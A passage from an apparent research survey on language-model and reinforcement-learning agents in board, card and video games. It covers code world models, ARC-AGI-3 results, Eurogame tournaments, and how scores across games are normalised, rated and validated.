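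4. When a test fails, the model receives the error message and rewrites the program. The system keeps several versions and favours repairing those that pass many tests or have had few repairs. It stops when every test passes or after 500 attempts.
5. During play, MCTS or ISMCTS runs 1,000 simulations in the program before each move.

Connect Four took two calls to the model on average, and a new chess-like game took about five. Hand of War, a new game with hidden information, took 144. The model also wrote functions that estimate who is winning, but these improved play in only two of the ten games.

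### Handling hidden cards

ISMCTS has to sample the hidden cards, so the model writes a second function to do this. The function takes one player's observations and actions and returns a complete game history consistent with them, including the deal and the opponent's moves.

Suppose two players each receive one card from a deck of a Jack, a Queen and a King, and our player holds the King. The function may assign the opponent the Jack or the Queen. The system tests the function's answer by replaying the imagined history in the program and checking that our player would have seen the same things. A history that assigns the opponent the King fails this test because our player holds that card.

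This test shows that a history is possible, but not how likely it is. If the opponent has just raised, a Queen may be more likely than a Jack, yet a function that returns each card half the time still passes. The search may therefore miss what an opponent's behaviour reveals, which matters a great deal in poker and in games like The Resistance.

In the easier version of the experiment, the recorded games include the hidden cards. In the harder version, they contain only what one player saw. The system then cannot compare the program's states with the true ones, so it relies mainly on the replay test.

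### How well did the programs play?

Lehrach and colleagues tested the method on ten two-player games, including four they had invented. The opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves, given the same rules and sample games. The table combines 100 games from each seat and uses the easier version for games with hidden information.

| Game | New | Hidden information | Result for the program and search | Games Gemini forfeited |
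|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-Tac-Toe | No | No | Won 2.5%, drew the rest | 0% |
| Connect Four | No | No | Won 100% | 1.5% |
| Backgammon | No | No | Won 100% | 100% |
| Generalised Tic-Tac-Toe | Yes | No | Won 91%, lost 8.5% | 0% |
| Generalised chess | Yes | No | Won 100% | 94.5% |
| Leduc poker | No | Yes | Ahead by 0.8 chips per game | 0% |
| Bargaining | No | Yes | 8.9 points to 4.0 | 0.5% |
| Gin Rummy | No | Yes | Ahead by 122 points per game | 99.5% |
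| Quadranto | Yes | Yes | Won 83%, lost 13% | 8% |
| Hand of War | Yes | Yes | Won 34%, lost 59% | 8% |

The researchers conclude that their method beat or matched Gemini in nine of the ten games, but the last column weakens that conclusion. A player forfeited by choosing an illegal move or failing to answer in time, and the arena didn't show Gemini which moves were legal. In backgammon, generalised chess and Gin Rummy, the results mostly show that Gemini couldn't follow the rules unaided. TAG always supplies the legal moves, so these wins are weak evidence of what would happen there. Connect Four and generalised Tic-Tac-Toe are better evidence, because the program and search won nearly all of those games through play rather than forfeits.

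In Gin Rummy, the program reproduced only about three-quarters of the test steps, and its player did slightly worse than an opponent that moved at random. Lehrach and colleagues attribute the program's errors to the game's multi-stage scoring procedure. Many modern tabletop games have longer rulebooks than Gin Rummy, although today's models write much better code than Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Hand of War, the program's player crashed or chose an illegal move in 50 of its 118 defeats.

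Lehrach and colleagues also trained PPO agents inside the programs. They had the language model write the code that converts structured text to the fixed-length list of numbers that PPO's networks need. After 10 million steps against a random opponent, the agents matched or beat Gemini in the nine games they were trained on (the researchers left out Gin Rummy). Search in the same program usually beat the PPO agents in games with no hidden information. Even so, the experiment suggests a way to train PPO on a new game without hand-written encodings.

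Lehrach and colleagues also matched search in the written program against search in the real game. They describe the two as similarly good in all the games without hidden information, but in their detailed figures, search in the written program won only 15 of 200 games of backgammon. That program had predicted 99.93% of the test steps correctly. Rare errors in important positions could explain the poor result.

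### Accurate programs that lose

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, shows how rare errors can have this effect. The study uses Lehrach and colleagues' generalised chess, played on a 5-by-5 board, and adds a rule that the player with more pieces wins if nobody has captured a general after 100 moves. In the original game, this would be a draw.

The new rule decides about half the games between players that search, but only 2.5% of games between random players, who seldom reach move 100. A program without the rule can therefore match every step of a sample of random games, but a search program that uses it will treat being a piece behind at move 100 as harmless.

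Aguilar Martín measured the effect of the missing rule by writing a program by hand that lacked only that rule. The program was right about more than 98% of the positions that came up in the search. A player using it scored 40.4% over 2,400 games against an opponent using the correct program, with draws counted as half a win. When both players used the correct program, the score was 49.5%.

If the rule decides a random game with probability $r$, a sample of $N$ games misses it with probability $(1-r)^N$. If missing it costs $\kappa$ in win rate, the expected loss is

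$$\kappa\,(1-r)^N$$

With $r = 0.025$ and 40 sample games, the chance of missing the rule is 36%, and the expected loss is about 3 percentage points. With the five sample games that Lehrach and colleagues used, the chance would be 88%. Getting it below 1% would take about 180 games.

Aguilar Martín then had GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, write the program 20 times from rules that omitted the tiebreak. Nine programs passed every test, and all nine came from samples in which the tiebreak never decided a game. They scored 34.5% against the correct program. With complete rules, all 20 programs passed and scored 47.1%, so the low score came mainly from the missing rule. The warning therefore applies to rulebooks with gaps and rules that a model misreads, and much less to a clear and complete rulebook.

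In 120 further runs with 40, 120 or 200 sample games, neither GPT-5.4 mini nor the full GPT-5.4 ever added the missing rule. In another 12 runs, the error messages showed the correct result next to the program's wrong one, but the models still didn't work out the rule. Aguilar Martín concludes that these models translate rules into code but don't infer missing ones. The experiments cover only one family of models.

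The same weakness affects games with hidden information. Aguilar Martín built a small game, Beacon, in which the important positions lie at the end of a sequence that random players almost never complete. A deliberately faulty function for guessing the hidden state made no errors in 8,156 checks over 2,000 random games, yet the player that used it lost every game. Replacing one of the random games with a game by a competent player exposed the fault.

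This suggests testing programs on games between strong players. But the competent player in Beacon searched with the correct rules, and an agent facing an unfamiliar game has no such reference. The agent could instead compare its program's predictions with what happens in its own games and repair the program as it plays. Lehrach and colleagues mention this possibility but wrote each program in advance to save computing time.

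### Can smaller models write the programs?

Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, tried to reduce the computing power the method needs. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer, to write a program in one attempt. They first trained the model to imitate correct programs for 23 games, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for passing automatic checks.

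On seven other games, its average score in the checks rose from 47.3% to 53.2%, compared with 66.7% for GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024. Most of that score comes from programs that run without crashing. On checks of whether a program follows the rules in specific situations, the small model scored 14.4%, up from 8.5%, and GPT-4o scored 33.8%. The small model's score for reconstructing hidden information rose from 3.3% to 5.3%.

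Serapio and colleagues didn't use the programs to play. Given Aguilar Martín's results, even a high score on the rule checks wouldn't guarantee good play, and a program that fails most of them would probably be useless to a search agent.

### Games without instructions

All these programs began with written rules. ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation, comes without instructions. The agent sees a grid and knows which actions are available, but not what they do. François Chollet, whose distinction between two kinds of generalisation was discussed earlier, co-founded the foundation.

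About 500 members of the public tried the games before the launch. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, each person had one attempt at a game, and at least two people beat each game. An agent's score depends on how many levels it completes and how few actions it needs.

Scores rose quickly. The leading models scored under 1% when the foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026 with the technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to the blogger ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap between frontier models*. By late July, the best score was 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

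In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, where a model carries forward only the notes it saves. It scored 99.9% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, which keeps the model's private reasoning between moves. Both figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

Zvi Mowshowitz gives newer scores on the standard setup in two posts from November 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3%. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100% on the adapted setup. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%, presumably on adapted setups.

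The newest result comes from a competition whose winners the foundation announced on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a team called Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. The winning programs are open source and run offline, so strong play in unfamiliar games no longer requires access to a large company's model.

GPT-6 Astra also learned efficiently. On the adapted setup, it used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median among people who completed the level. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could solve the games.

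GPT-6 Astra's approach resembles the Code World Model method. It recorded each game's rules and objects in a compact notation of its own. When the testers let it run code, it wrote simulators and search programs for individual games. In a maze with guards, it began with a route-finding program, added combat rules, modelled the guards' patrols and checked its predictions against what happened.

GPT-6 Astra infers rules from play, which the GPT-5.4 models in Aguilar Martín's study failed to do. Astra is newer, but the tasks also differ. An ARC-AGI-3 agent chooses its own experiments, and the rules it needs take effect often. A tiebreak that decides one random game in 40 would be much harder to discover.

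ARC-AGI-3 also leaves out much of what makes tabletop games difficult. Its games have one player and, as ARC Prize acknowledges, deterministic rules, so they have no shuffles, dice or opponents with hidden cards. Near-perfect scores are very strong evidence that current models can learn the rules and goals of unfamiliar games, but only indirect evidence about whether they can bluff in Love Letter or negotiate a trade in Catan.

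### Fast games

Language models have done less well in video games that depend on movement. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026), the comparison mentioned earlier, ranked PPO agents first in 14 of 16 Atari games. Each PPO agent had trained on the game it played, while the language models received written instructions and recent images. The game paused while a model generated its answer, so slow answers don't explain the gap.

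The models often misjudged which way an object was moving. When given the full history of a run, they sometimes repeated an earlier series of actions regardless of the new images. A shorter history, with three recent clips and up to three that had earned a reward, reduced the input from more than 100,000 tokens to about 5,000.

The 14 wins may already be out of date, because the comparison included none of the models released in November. Its strongest language models were Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Fu and colleagues also excluded board and card games because they wanted to test the perception of motion. Their results therefore don't show that PPO would beat a language model at Exploding Kittens, where nothing moves between turns. Testing that would require both to play the same tabletop games against the same opponents.

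### How new is a new game?

Atari games don't count as unseen for a language model, since people have written about them for decades. The same problem affects most tabletop games. A model that opens well in Catan may be working out the value of each settlement site or repeating advice from a strategy guide.

Aguilar Martín found signs that GPT-5.4 mini was recalling games it already knew. The model wrote correct programs for Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect Four at the first attempt. When it was given no written rules, two of its five programs for generalised Tic-Tac-Toe still passed the tests, apparently because it already knew similar games. None of its five programs for generalised chess passed.

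Partial knowledge can also mislead a model. When asked about Trike, a board game from 2020, the model answered that it didn't reliably know the rules. But when it had to write a program from sample games alone, it confidently included wrong rules, and all five attempts failed. A familiar game with one changed rule might cause similar mistakes.

New games avoid this problem only temporarily. Lehrach and colleagues published theirs in October 2025, after GPT-5.4's training data ended, so Aguilar Martín could still treat generalised chess as new. The training data of later models may include its rules. ARC Prize keeps some of its games private.

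A benchmark can also keep producing new games. *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* introduced gg-bench, in which a language model invents games and turns them into programs. Reinforcement learning agents then train on the games and serve as opponents for the models under test. If the games leak into training data, researchers can generate more.

This approach has two weaknesses. A language model may build its games from mechanics that other models know well, so a game can have a new name and still be familiar. The program may also differ from the written rules, so a model could lose because it read the rules correctly. The low rule scores that Serapio and colleagues measured suggest this is a risk with weaker models, so generated games need careful checking.

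For TAG, variants would be an easier alternative. Researchers could rename Love Letter's cards, change some of their values and effects, and test a model on both versions, giving it the full rules and legal moves each time. If it did well in the original but much worse in an equally difficult variant, some of its skill was probably recall. They could also withhold the rules, as *DiG-bench* (2026) does for its text games, to see how much a model depends on them. A PPO agent trained only on the original Love Letter could play the variant too, provided both versions used the same encoding, so researchers could give both kinds of agent the same test.

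## What does a score over many games measure, and what does it miss?

A fair comparison between trained agents and language models would need many games, and the results would come in different units, such as points in Sushi Go!, wins in Love Letter and finishing places in a four-player game. Researchers have to put these results on a common scale to produce one ranking, and the choice of scale can determine which system ranks first.

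### Putting unlike games on one scale

A win rate works for any game with a winner, but it doesn't distinguish second place from last, and the average win rate falls as the number of players rises. A *placement score* avoids both problems by measuring the fraction of opponents an agent finishes ahead of, with a tie counting as half. In a three-player game, first place scores 1, second 0.5 and last 0. The average across all players is 0.5 for any number of players.

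Normalised scores also reflect the size of a victory. As in Procgen, researchers rescale each game's points so that a low reference score becomes 0 and a high one becomes 1. The averages across games then depend on the reference scores. In this invented example, the low reference is 0 in both games and the high reference in Game 1 is 100.

| | Points in Game 1 | Points in Game 2 | Average if Game 2's high reference is 100 | Average if it is 50 |
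|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60 | 30 | 0.450 | 0.600 |
| Agent B | 40 | 45 | 0.425 | 0.650 |

Agent A leads if the reference is a perfect score of 100, and Agent B leads if the reference is a good human player's score of 50. Both references are reasonable. *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models* (2025), which proposes a family of text games as a test of general ability, recommends publishing a histogram of the scores on all tasks before any average.

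Ratings have the advantage of taking the strength of opponents into account. The Bradley–Terry model gives each agent $i$ a rating $E_i$, chosen so that the predicted results fit the real ones as closely as possible. On the Elo scale, the predicted probability that $i$ beats $j$ is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_j - E_i)/400}}$$

Suppose agent A beats opponents rated 1600 in 30% of games, and agent B beats opponents rated 1400 in 40%. Solving the formula for each agent's rating gives $1600 + 400\log_{10}(0.3/0.7)$, or about 1453, for A and $1400 + 400\log_{10}(0.4/0.6)$, or about 1330, for B. A's rating is about 123 points higher, even though its win rate is lower.

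The same thing can happen in practice. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the ten-game test mentioned earlier. In Harmonies, a game about building landscapes, an agent based on DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 7 out of a possible 24 against its opponents, and one based on GPT-5.6-Terra scored 9. Yet the DeepSeek agent had the higher rating, 1358 to 1328, presumably because it met stronger opponents. Each agent played only 12 matches of Harmonies, so neither ranking is certain.

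Counting wins instead of points can also change how agents rank. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models play more than 40,000 matches of 50 computer-generated betting games, which resemble poker with extra rules. The rankings by chips won and by matches won correlated at only 0.77. The models were told to maximise chips, so ranking them by wins would penalise some of them for following instructions.

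### Ten Eurogames and twelve agents

Zhang and colleagues' test, DECE, uses ten Eurogames, a style of board game in which players make long-term investments, compete for shared resources and can win in several ways. The games are Splendor, Century: Spice Road, Wingspan, Azul, Harmonies, Carcassonne, 7 Wonders, The Castles of Burgundy, Brass: Birmingham and Ark Nova.

Each agent is a language model combined with a *harness*, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a way to act. The 12 agents were built from nine models and four harnesses. They played 480 three-player matches, 48 for each game. Each agent played every game 12 times, four times in each seat. The game software showed each agent the information available to its seat and the legal actions. The table shows placement scores for some of the agents.

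| Agent | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol with OpenCode | 75.6% | Splendor, 54.2% | Century and Burgundy, 87.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol with Codex | 75.4% | Five games, 66.7% | Brass and Ark Nova, 95.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max with Qwen Code | 70.2% | Ark Nova, 37.5% | Carcassonne, 91.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro with DSH | 60.4% | Seven games, 58.3% | Carcassonne and 7 Wonders, 66.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra with Codex | 50.2% | Azul, 33.3% | Brass, 79.2% |
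| ISMCTS | 44.6% | Wingspan, 0% | Brass, 83.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus with OpenCode | 16.0% | Century, 0% | 7 Wonders, 41.7% |

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a ranking carries over to another game by leaving out one game at a time. They ranked the agents by their average over the other nine and compared this with the ranking in the tenth. They measured agreement with Kendall's correlation, which is roughly the share of agent pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.664 and ranged from 0.49 for Splendor to 0.86 for Carcassonne. In 83.9% of pairs, the agent that was ahead over nine games was also ahead in the tenth, compared with 50% for guessing.

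Among these agents, a good part of playing strength is common to all ten games. But their averages range from 16% to 76%, so many pairs of agents are easy to rank. The test also covers only a tenth game of the same general type as the other nine.

Some of the remaining disagreement is probably noise. When the researchers split each game's 48 matches into random halves, the rankings from the two halves correlated at 0.469 on average, and at only 0.18 in Splendor. Rankings from so few matches are unreliable even within a single game, so agreement between games might rise above 0.664 with more matches.

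The averages hide large differences between games. GPT-5.6-Terra averaged a middling 50.2%, but it scored 75.0% over Century, Brass and Ark Nova and 36.8% over Azul, Harmonies and Carcassonne. Choosing these groups after seeing the results exaggerates the gap, but chance is unlikely to explain all of it, since the 95% intervals for Ark Nova (60% to 90%) and Azul (13% to 56%) don't overlap. DeepSeek V4 Pro, by contrast, was slightly above average in every game.

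ISMCTS, the search method for games with hidden information, has the widest spread of scores across games. It had up to 1,024 simulations per decision and hand-written rules of thumb for each game, and it played 60 extra matches against pairs of language-model agents. It averaged 44.6%, higher than five of the 12 language-model agents, while a player moving at random averaged 0.8%. It lost to every opponent in Wingspan, but in Brass only one language-model agent scored higher. Six matches per game give only rough figures, but the gap between Wingspan and Brass is so wide that it can't be mostly luck.

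### How much depends on the harness?

Three of the models in DECE played with two harnesses each. Qwen3.8-Max did 11.9 percentage points better on average with Qwen Code than with OpenCode, but its results with Qwen Code ranged from 42 points better in Burgundy to 33 points worse in Ark Nova. GPT-5.6-Sol had almost identical averages with Codex and OpenCode, although with Codex it did 29 points better in Brass and 21 points worse in Century. DeepSeek V4 Pro did 6.3 points better with DSH than with OpenCode, which could be chance.

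Agents in the main tournament didn't all face the same opponents, so Zhang and colleagues ran two further studies. Within each study, every harness played with the same seed, seat and opponents. The table gives the placement scores. Qwen3.8-Flash has two sets because the opponents differed between the studies.

| Study | Model | Game | OpenCode | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (72 matches) | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Splendor | 50.0% | 55.6% |
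| | | 7 Wonders | 66.7% | 61.1% |
| | Qwen3.8-Flash | Splendor | 38.9% | 55.6% |
| | | 7 Wonders | 27.8% | 72.2% |
| Second (48 matches) | Qwen3.8-Flash | Splendor | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| | | 7 Wonders | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| | Qwen3.8-Max | Splendor | 33.3% | 91.7% |
| | | 7 Wonders | 75.0% | 83.3% |

In the first study, DeepSeek V4 Flash led Qwen3.8-Flash by 58% to 33% over the two games with OpenCode, but trailed it by 58% to 64% with Qwen Code. This reversal could be chance, since the 95% interval for the change in the gap runs from −6 to 69 points. The clearest result is Qwen3.8-Max's improvement in Splendor, which occurred in all six matched pairs, but it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for four comparisons.

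A harness may also score better just because it uses more computing power. In the main tournament, a match with Qwen3.8-Max cost about $48 on average with Qwen Code and $15 with OpenCode. GPT-5.6-Sol with OpenCode also cost about $15 and had a higher average score than Qwen3.8-Max with either harness. The practical remedy is to name the harness with every score and publish the cost, as DECE does. This still doesn't show which part of a harness helps, because harnesses differ in tools, prompts and memory at once.

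### Opponents and cycles

Placement scores and ratings are relative to the other players. If the organisers had added three random players to DECE, the other agents' placement scores would have risen without any of them playing better. Programs like ISMCTS can serve as fixed references, though the Gin Rummy results showed how misleading these references can be.

In small games, models can be tested against a more absolute standard, an equilibrium strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Shadarevian and colleagues calculated one for 27 of their 50 betting games. Five leading models broke even against these strategies, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. But the hardest games, where models differ most, were too large to solve. Breaking even also doesn't show that a model can take advantage of a weak opponent. In five solved games against fixed programs, GPT-5.4 played almost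 perfectly when it knew the program's strategy, but when it didn't, it got 81% of the way from the worst possible result to the best.

The ratings also carried over, at least roughly, to those programs, which weren't language models. A model rated one chip per game higher than another won about 0.9 chips more against programs whose strategy it didn't know, although the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 1.58.

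A single rating per agent can't represent a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 70% of games. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same rating and predicts 50% for every match. Average win rates then depend on which agents take part. Adding a second copy of B raises A's average from 50% to 57% and lowers C's to 43%.

Nash averaging, a method from game theory, removes the effect of copies. It finds a mixture of agents that no single agent can beat on average, and scores every agent against that mixture. In the example, A, B and C each make up a third of the mixture however many copies of B take part, so all three get the same score. However, the mixture may consist of only a few agents, and small errors in the win rates can change which agents it includes.

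It is simpler to publish the results for every pair and look for cycles. In the betting games, 47 of the 66 possible pairs of models met. The higher-rated model was ahead in 41 of them, and none of the six exceptions was statistically significant, so cycles don't seem to be a serious problem there. In DECE, each pair of agents met only about twice per game, far too few times to reveal a cycle within one game. A third player also makes the results for a pair harder to interpret, because A may finish ahead of B only when C's choices happen to hurt B.

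### Which games, and how many runs?

The choice of games determines how much each kind of game counts towards the average score. Qwen3.8-Max with Qwen Code led or tied for first in five of DECE's ten games but came third on average. It was strongest in the four games with spatial boards and no hidden hands (Azul, Harmonies, Carcassonne and Burgundy), where it averaged 84.9%, compared with 60.4% in the other six. It would have ranked first if such games had made up more than about two-thirds of the collection instead of two-fifths.

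An agent's ranking can also depend on the number of players. Zhang and colleagues ran extra two-player matches of Splendor, and the ranking had almost no correlation (0.07) with the three-player ranking. In Brass the correlation was 0.70. Both comparisons rest on 12 appearances per agent, so part of the disagreement in Splendor is probably noise.

One remedy is to state which kinds of game a collection covers. The properties that Piette and colleagues listed for Ludii, such as the role of chance and the average length of a game, could show which kinds are missing. Some of these properties come from simulated games, so they depend on who is playing. A property may also fail to predict which games an agent finds hard. For example, three of DECE's spatial games were among GPT-5.6-Terra's worst, but two were among its best, and it averaged 51% in the spatial games and 49% in the others.

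Another remedy is to generate games. Shadarevian and colleagues' generator produced 12,351 candidates, of which 2,000 passed checks for fairness and length. From these they chose 50 that differed as much as possible. Rankings from random sets of 12 games had a median correlation of 0.94 with the full ranking, so the exact choice of games hardly mattered. But all 50 are two-player betting games, and a larger sample from the same generator would still leave out games like Wingspan.

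Testing on new games also guards against developers preparing for specific games. Luo and colleagues describe a harness with which Claude Opus 5 reached 100% on all 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, after its developer had worked on those games. The model's best score was 30.2% on the standard setup, which uses games that aren't public.

All of this is harder to judge with few matches and training runs. Zhang and colleagues calculate intervals by resampling whole matches, because the results of three players in one match aren't independent. The interval for GPT-5.6-Terra's average runs from 43% to 57%. It describes how that average might vary if the same agents played the same ten games again, so the score in an eleventh game could fall well outside it.

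Luo and colleagues also discuss the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the results before averaging so that one extreme training run can't distort the score. Across a collection of games, however, it could also drop the games an agent can't play at all, which may be the most informative.

### Encodings, controls and the clock

A score also depends on how the game is encoded for the agent. Trying several encodings for each game would show whether the doubts about Dots and Boxes apply to other games, but it would require more training runs. Automatic encodings like Ludii's are another remedy, though they may suit some games better than others. No format is neutral between types of agent, since text favours language models and a fixed list of numbers favours networks like PyTAG's.

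The effect isn't always large. Luo and colleagues report results from GameWorld, a set of 34 browser games in which models used either a keyboard and mouse or named commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 19.4% of tasks with the keyboard and mouse and 20.6% with the commands. Qwen3-VL-235B did slightly worse with the commands.

Timing can matter far more. In *Gym-Anything-RT*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) had coding agents build 100 small video games, then ran them at different speeds. In one game, the player enters a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. The table shows how many games GPT-6 Astra passed at the hardest level.

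| Condition | Games passed |
|---|---|
| Real time | 9.0% |
| 4 times slower | 17% |
| 16 times slower | 48% |
| 64 times slower | 57% |
| Paused while the model thinks | 75.0% |
| Real time, with permission to write code | 31.0% |

Letting the model write code helped because it could write a short program to watch the screen and react. For the moving keyboard, the program found each key and clicked it within a fifth of a second. Raising the model's reasoning effort from low to very high increased its score from 58% to 75% in games that paused to wait for it, but only from 8% to 9% in real time. One of the researchers, seeing the games for the first time, passed 9 out of 20 in real time.

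Giving a model the rules also raised its score. GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, passed 11.3% of the games with unfamiliar controls, and 16.2% when its instructions explained how the controls and the game world worked.

A tabletop game doesn't advance until the player moves, so a score measured with the game paused while the agent decides is the closer comparison. But the search agents in TAG often had 50 milliseconds per decision, and a language model would forfeit every game under that limit. A comparison between search agents and language models has to set a time limit, and that choice alone could determine the winner.

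### What do most collections leave out?

Most collections of games measure how well an agent plays, but not how quickly it learned. In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents on 20 new text games with hidden and often odd rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion, but hard work doesn't. Agents had five attempts per game, or ten for the hardest, and could use what they remembered from earlier attempts.

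Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 61.0 out of 100, but Qwen 3.8 Max improved most between its early and late attempts. Qwen 3.8 Max averaged 51.1 and gained 25.2 points, compared with a gain of 23.0 for Claude Opus 5.5. The difference in gains is small, and an agent that starts lower has more room to improve, so the gain needs to appear next to the average. Memory raised Claude Opus 5's average from 36.6, when it kept nothing between attempts, to 53.8 with the OpenCode harness.

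The best human players reached a higher peak score than any agent, 84.3 compared with 80.1, but had a lower average, 53.5. Li and colleagues selected these players by their peak scores, so the comparison of peaks favours them. The players tried more varied strategies and repeated themselves less. For trained agents, the equivalent measure would be the number of practice games needed to reach a given win rate.

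A score over many games may also fail to measure how well an agent cooperates with unfamiliar partners. DECE's games are all competitive, like those in the published PyTAG results. Even a high score in a cooperative game may come from a team of identical agents. In Hanabi, for example, such a team might treat a hint about a red card as a signal to play the leftmost card, which a new partner wouldn't understand. Pairing separately trained agents would expose this problem, but the score would still depend on the choice of partners, much as competitive scores depend on the choice of opponents.

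DECE has no negotiation either, because its players can't send messages, so a model's rank in Splendor can't show whether it would make good trades in Catan. Zhang and colleagues list some benchmarks that come closer to testing negotiation. MindGames tests trust and deception in four social games, and FinBoardBench includes negotiation in financial games such as Monopoly.

### Does rank in games predict anything else?

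People often treat a game score as a sign of wider ability, so the most important question is whether agents that rank highly in games also do well elsewhere. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) argues that this should be the main standard and proposes replacing average scores with *predictive validity*, the correlation between agents' ranks inside a test and their ranks outside it. A correlation describes a whole group of agents, so it seems better suited to choosing a benchmark than to ranking one agent. The paper ends with a plan for a pilot study, so the proposal still needs testing.

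The best evidence in favour comes from the betting games. Shadarevian and colleagues used the ranking from their 50 games to predict results in others. The correlation was 0.96 for ten new betting games and 0.83 for ten generated games without betting. They then built six quite different games: three card games, a board game, a market and a negotiation. The correlation ranged from 0.66 to 0.88 for individual games and was 0.95 for all six combined.

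The same pattern would appear if some models were better at everything, so the researchers controlled for scores on LMArena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. The correlation with the six games was still 0.90, but with only ten models its 95% interval runs from 0.34 to 1.00. The market and the negotiation are also games, with fixed rules and the same software, so they are a step towards real markets and negotiations but can't replace tests in real ones.

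*General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025) compares models' game scores with their results on 20 established non-game tests and finds positive correlations. Scores in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, were strongly related to scores in mathematics and coding, while scores in Tetris and 2048 were strongly related to scores on pattern recognition tests. With 20 tests and several games, some strong correlations would appear by chance.

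*On the Measure of a Model* (2025) found much weaker links, as models that did better on the older ARC-AGI puzzles weren't reliably better on LMArena or on practical tasks such as extracting names from text. This is only indirect evidence about tabletop games, because those puzzles are single questions with no opponent or sequence of moves. LMArena also measures which answers people like rather than how useful a model is.

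Even a strong correlation might not justify running games. *PACE* (2026) argues that cheaper tests may already measure most of what a model needs to act as an agent. For example, fixing software bugs requires planning, writing code and checking it, and ordinary tests cover all three. If the same applies to games, a short set of questions could predict a model's rank in Splendor, and the matches would add little information. The comparison that controlled for LMArena suggests that games add some information, but LMArena is only one of many possible controls.

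All these studies concern language models, which can take a maths test and play a card game with the same weights. PyTAG's single-game networks can't, so for them the question has to be about learning methods. A good benchmark would rank methods in the same order as, say, a set of robotics tasks does. Checking this would require testing several methods, not only PPO, on both the games and the robotics tasks.
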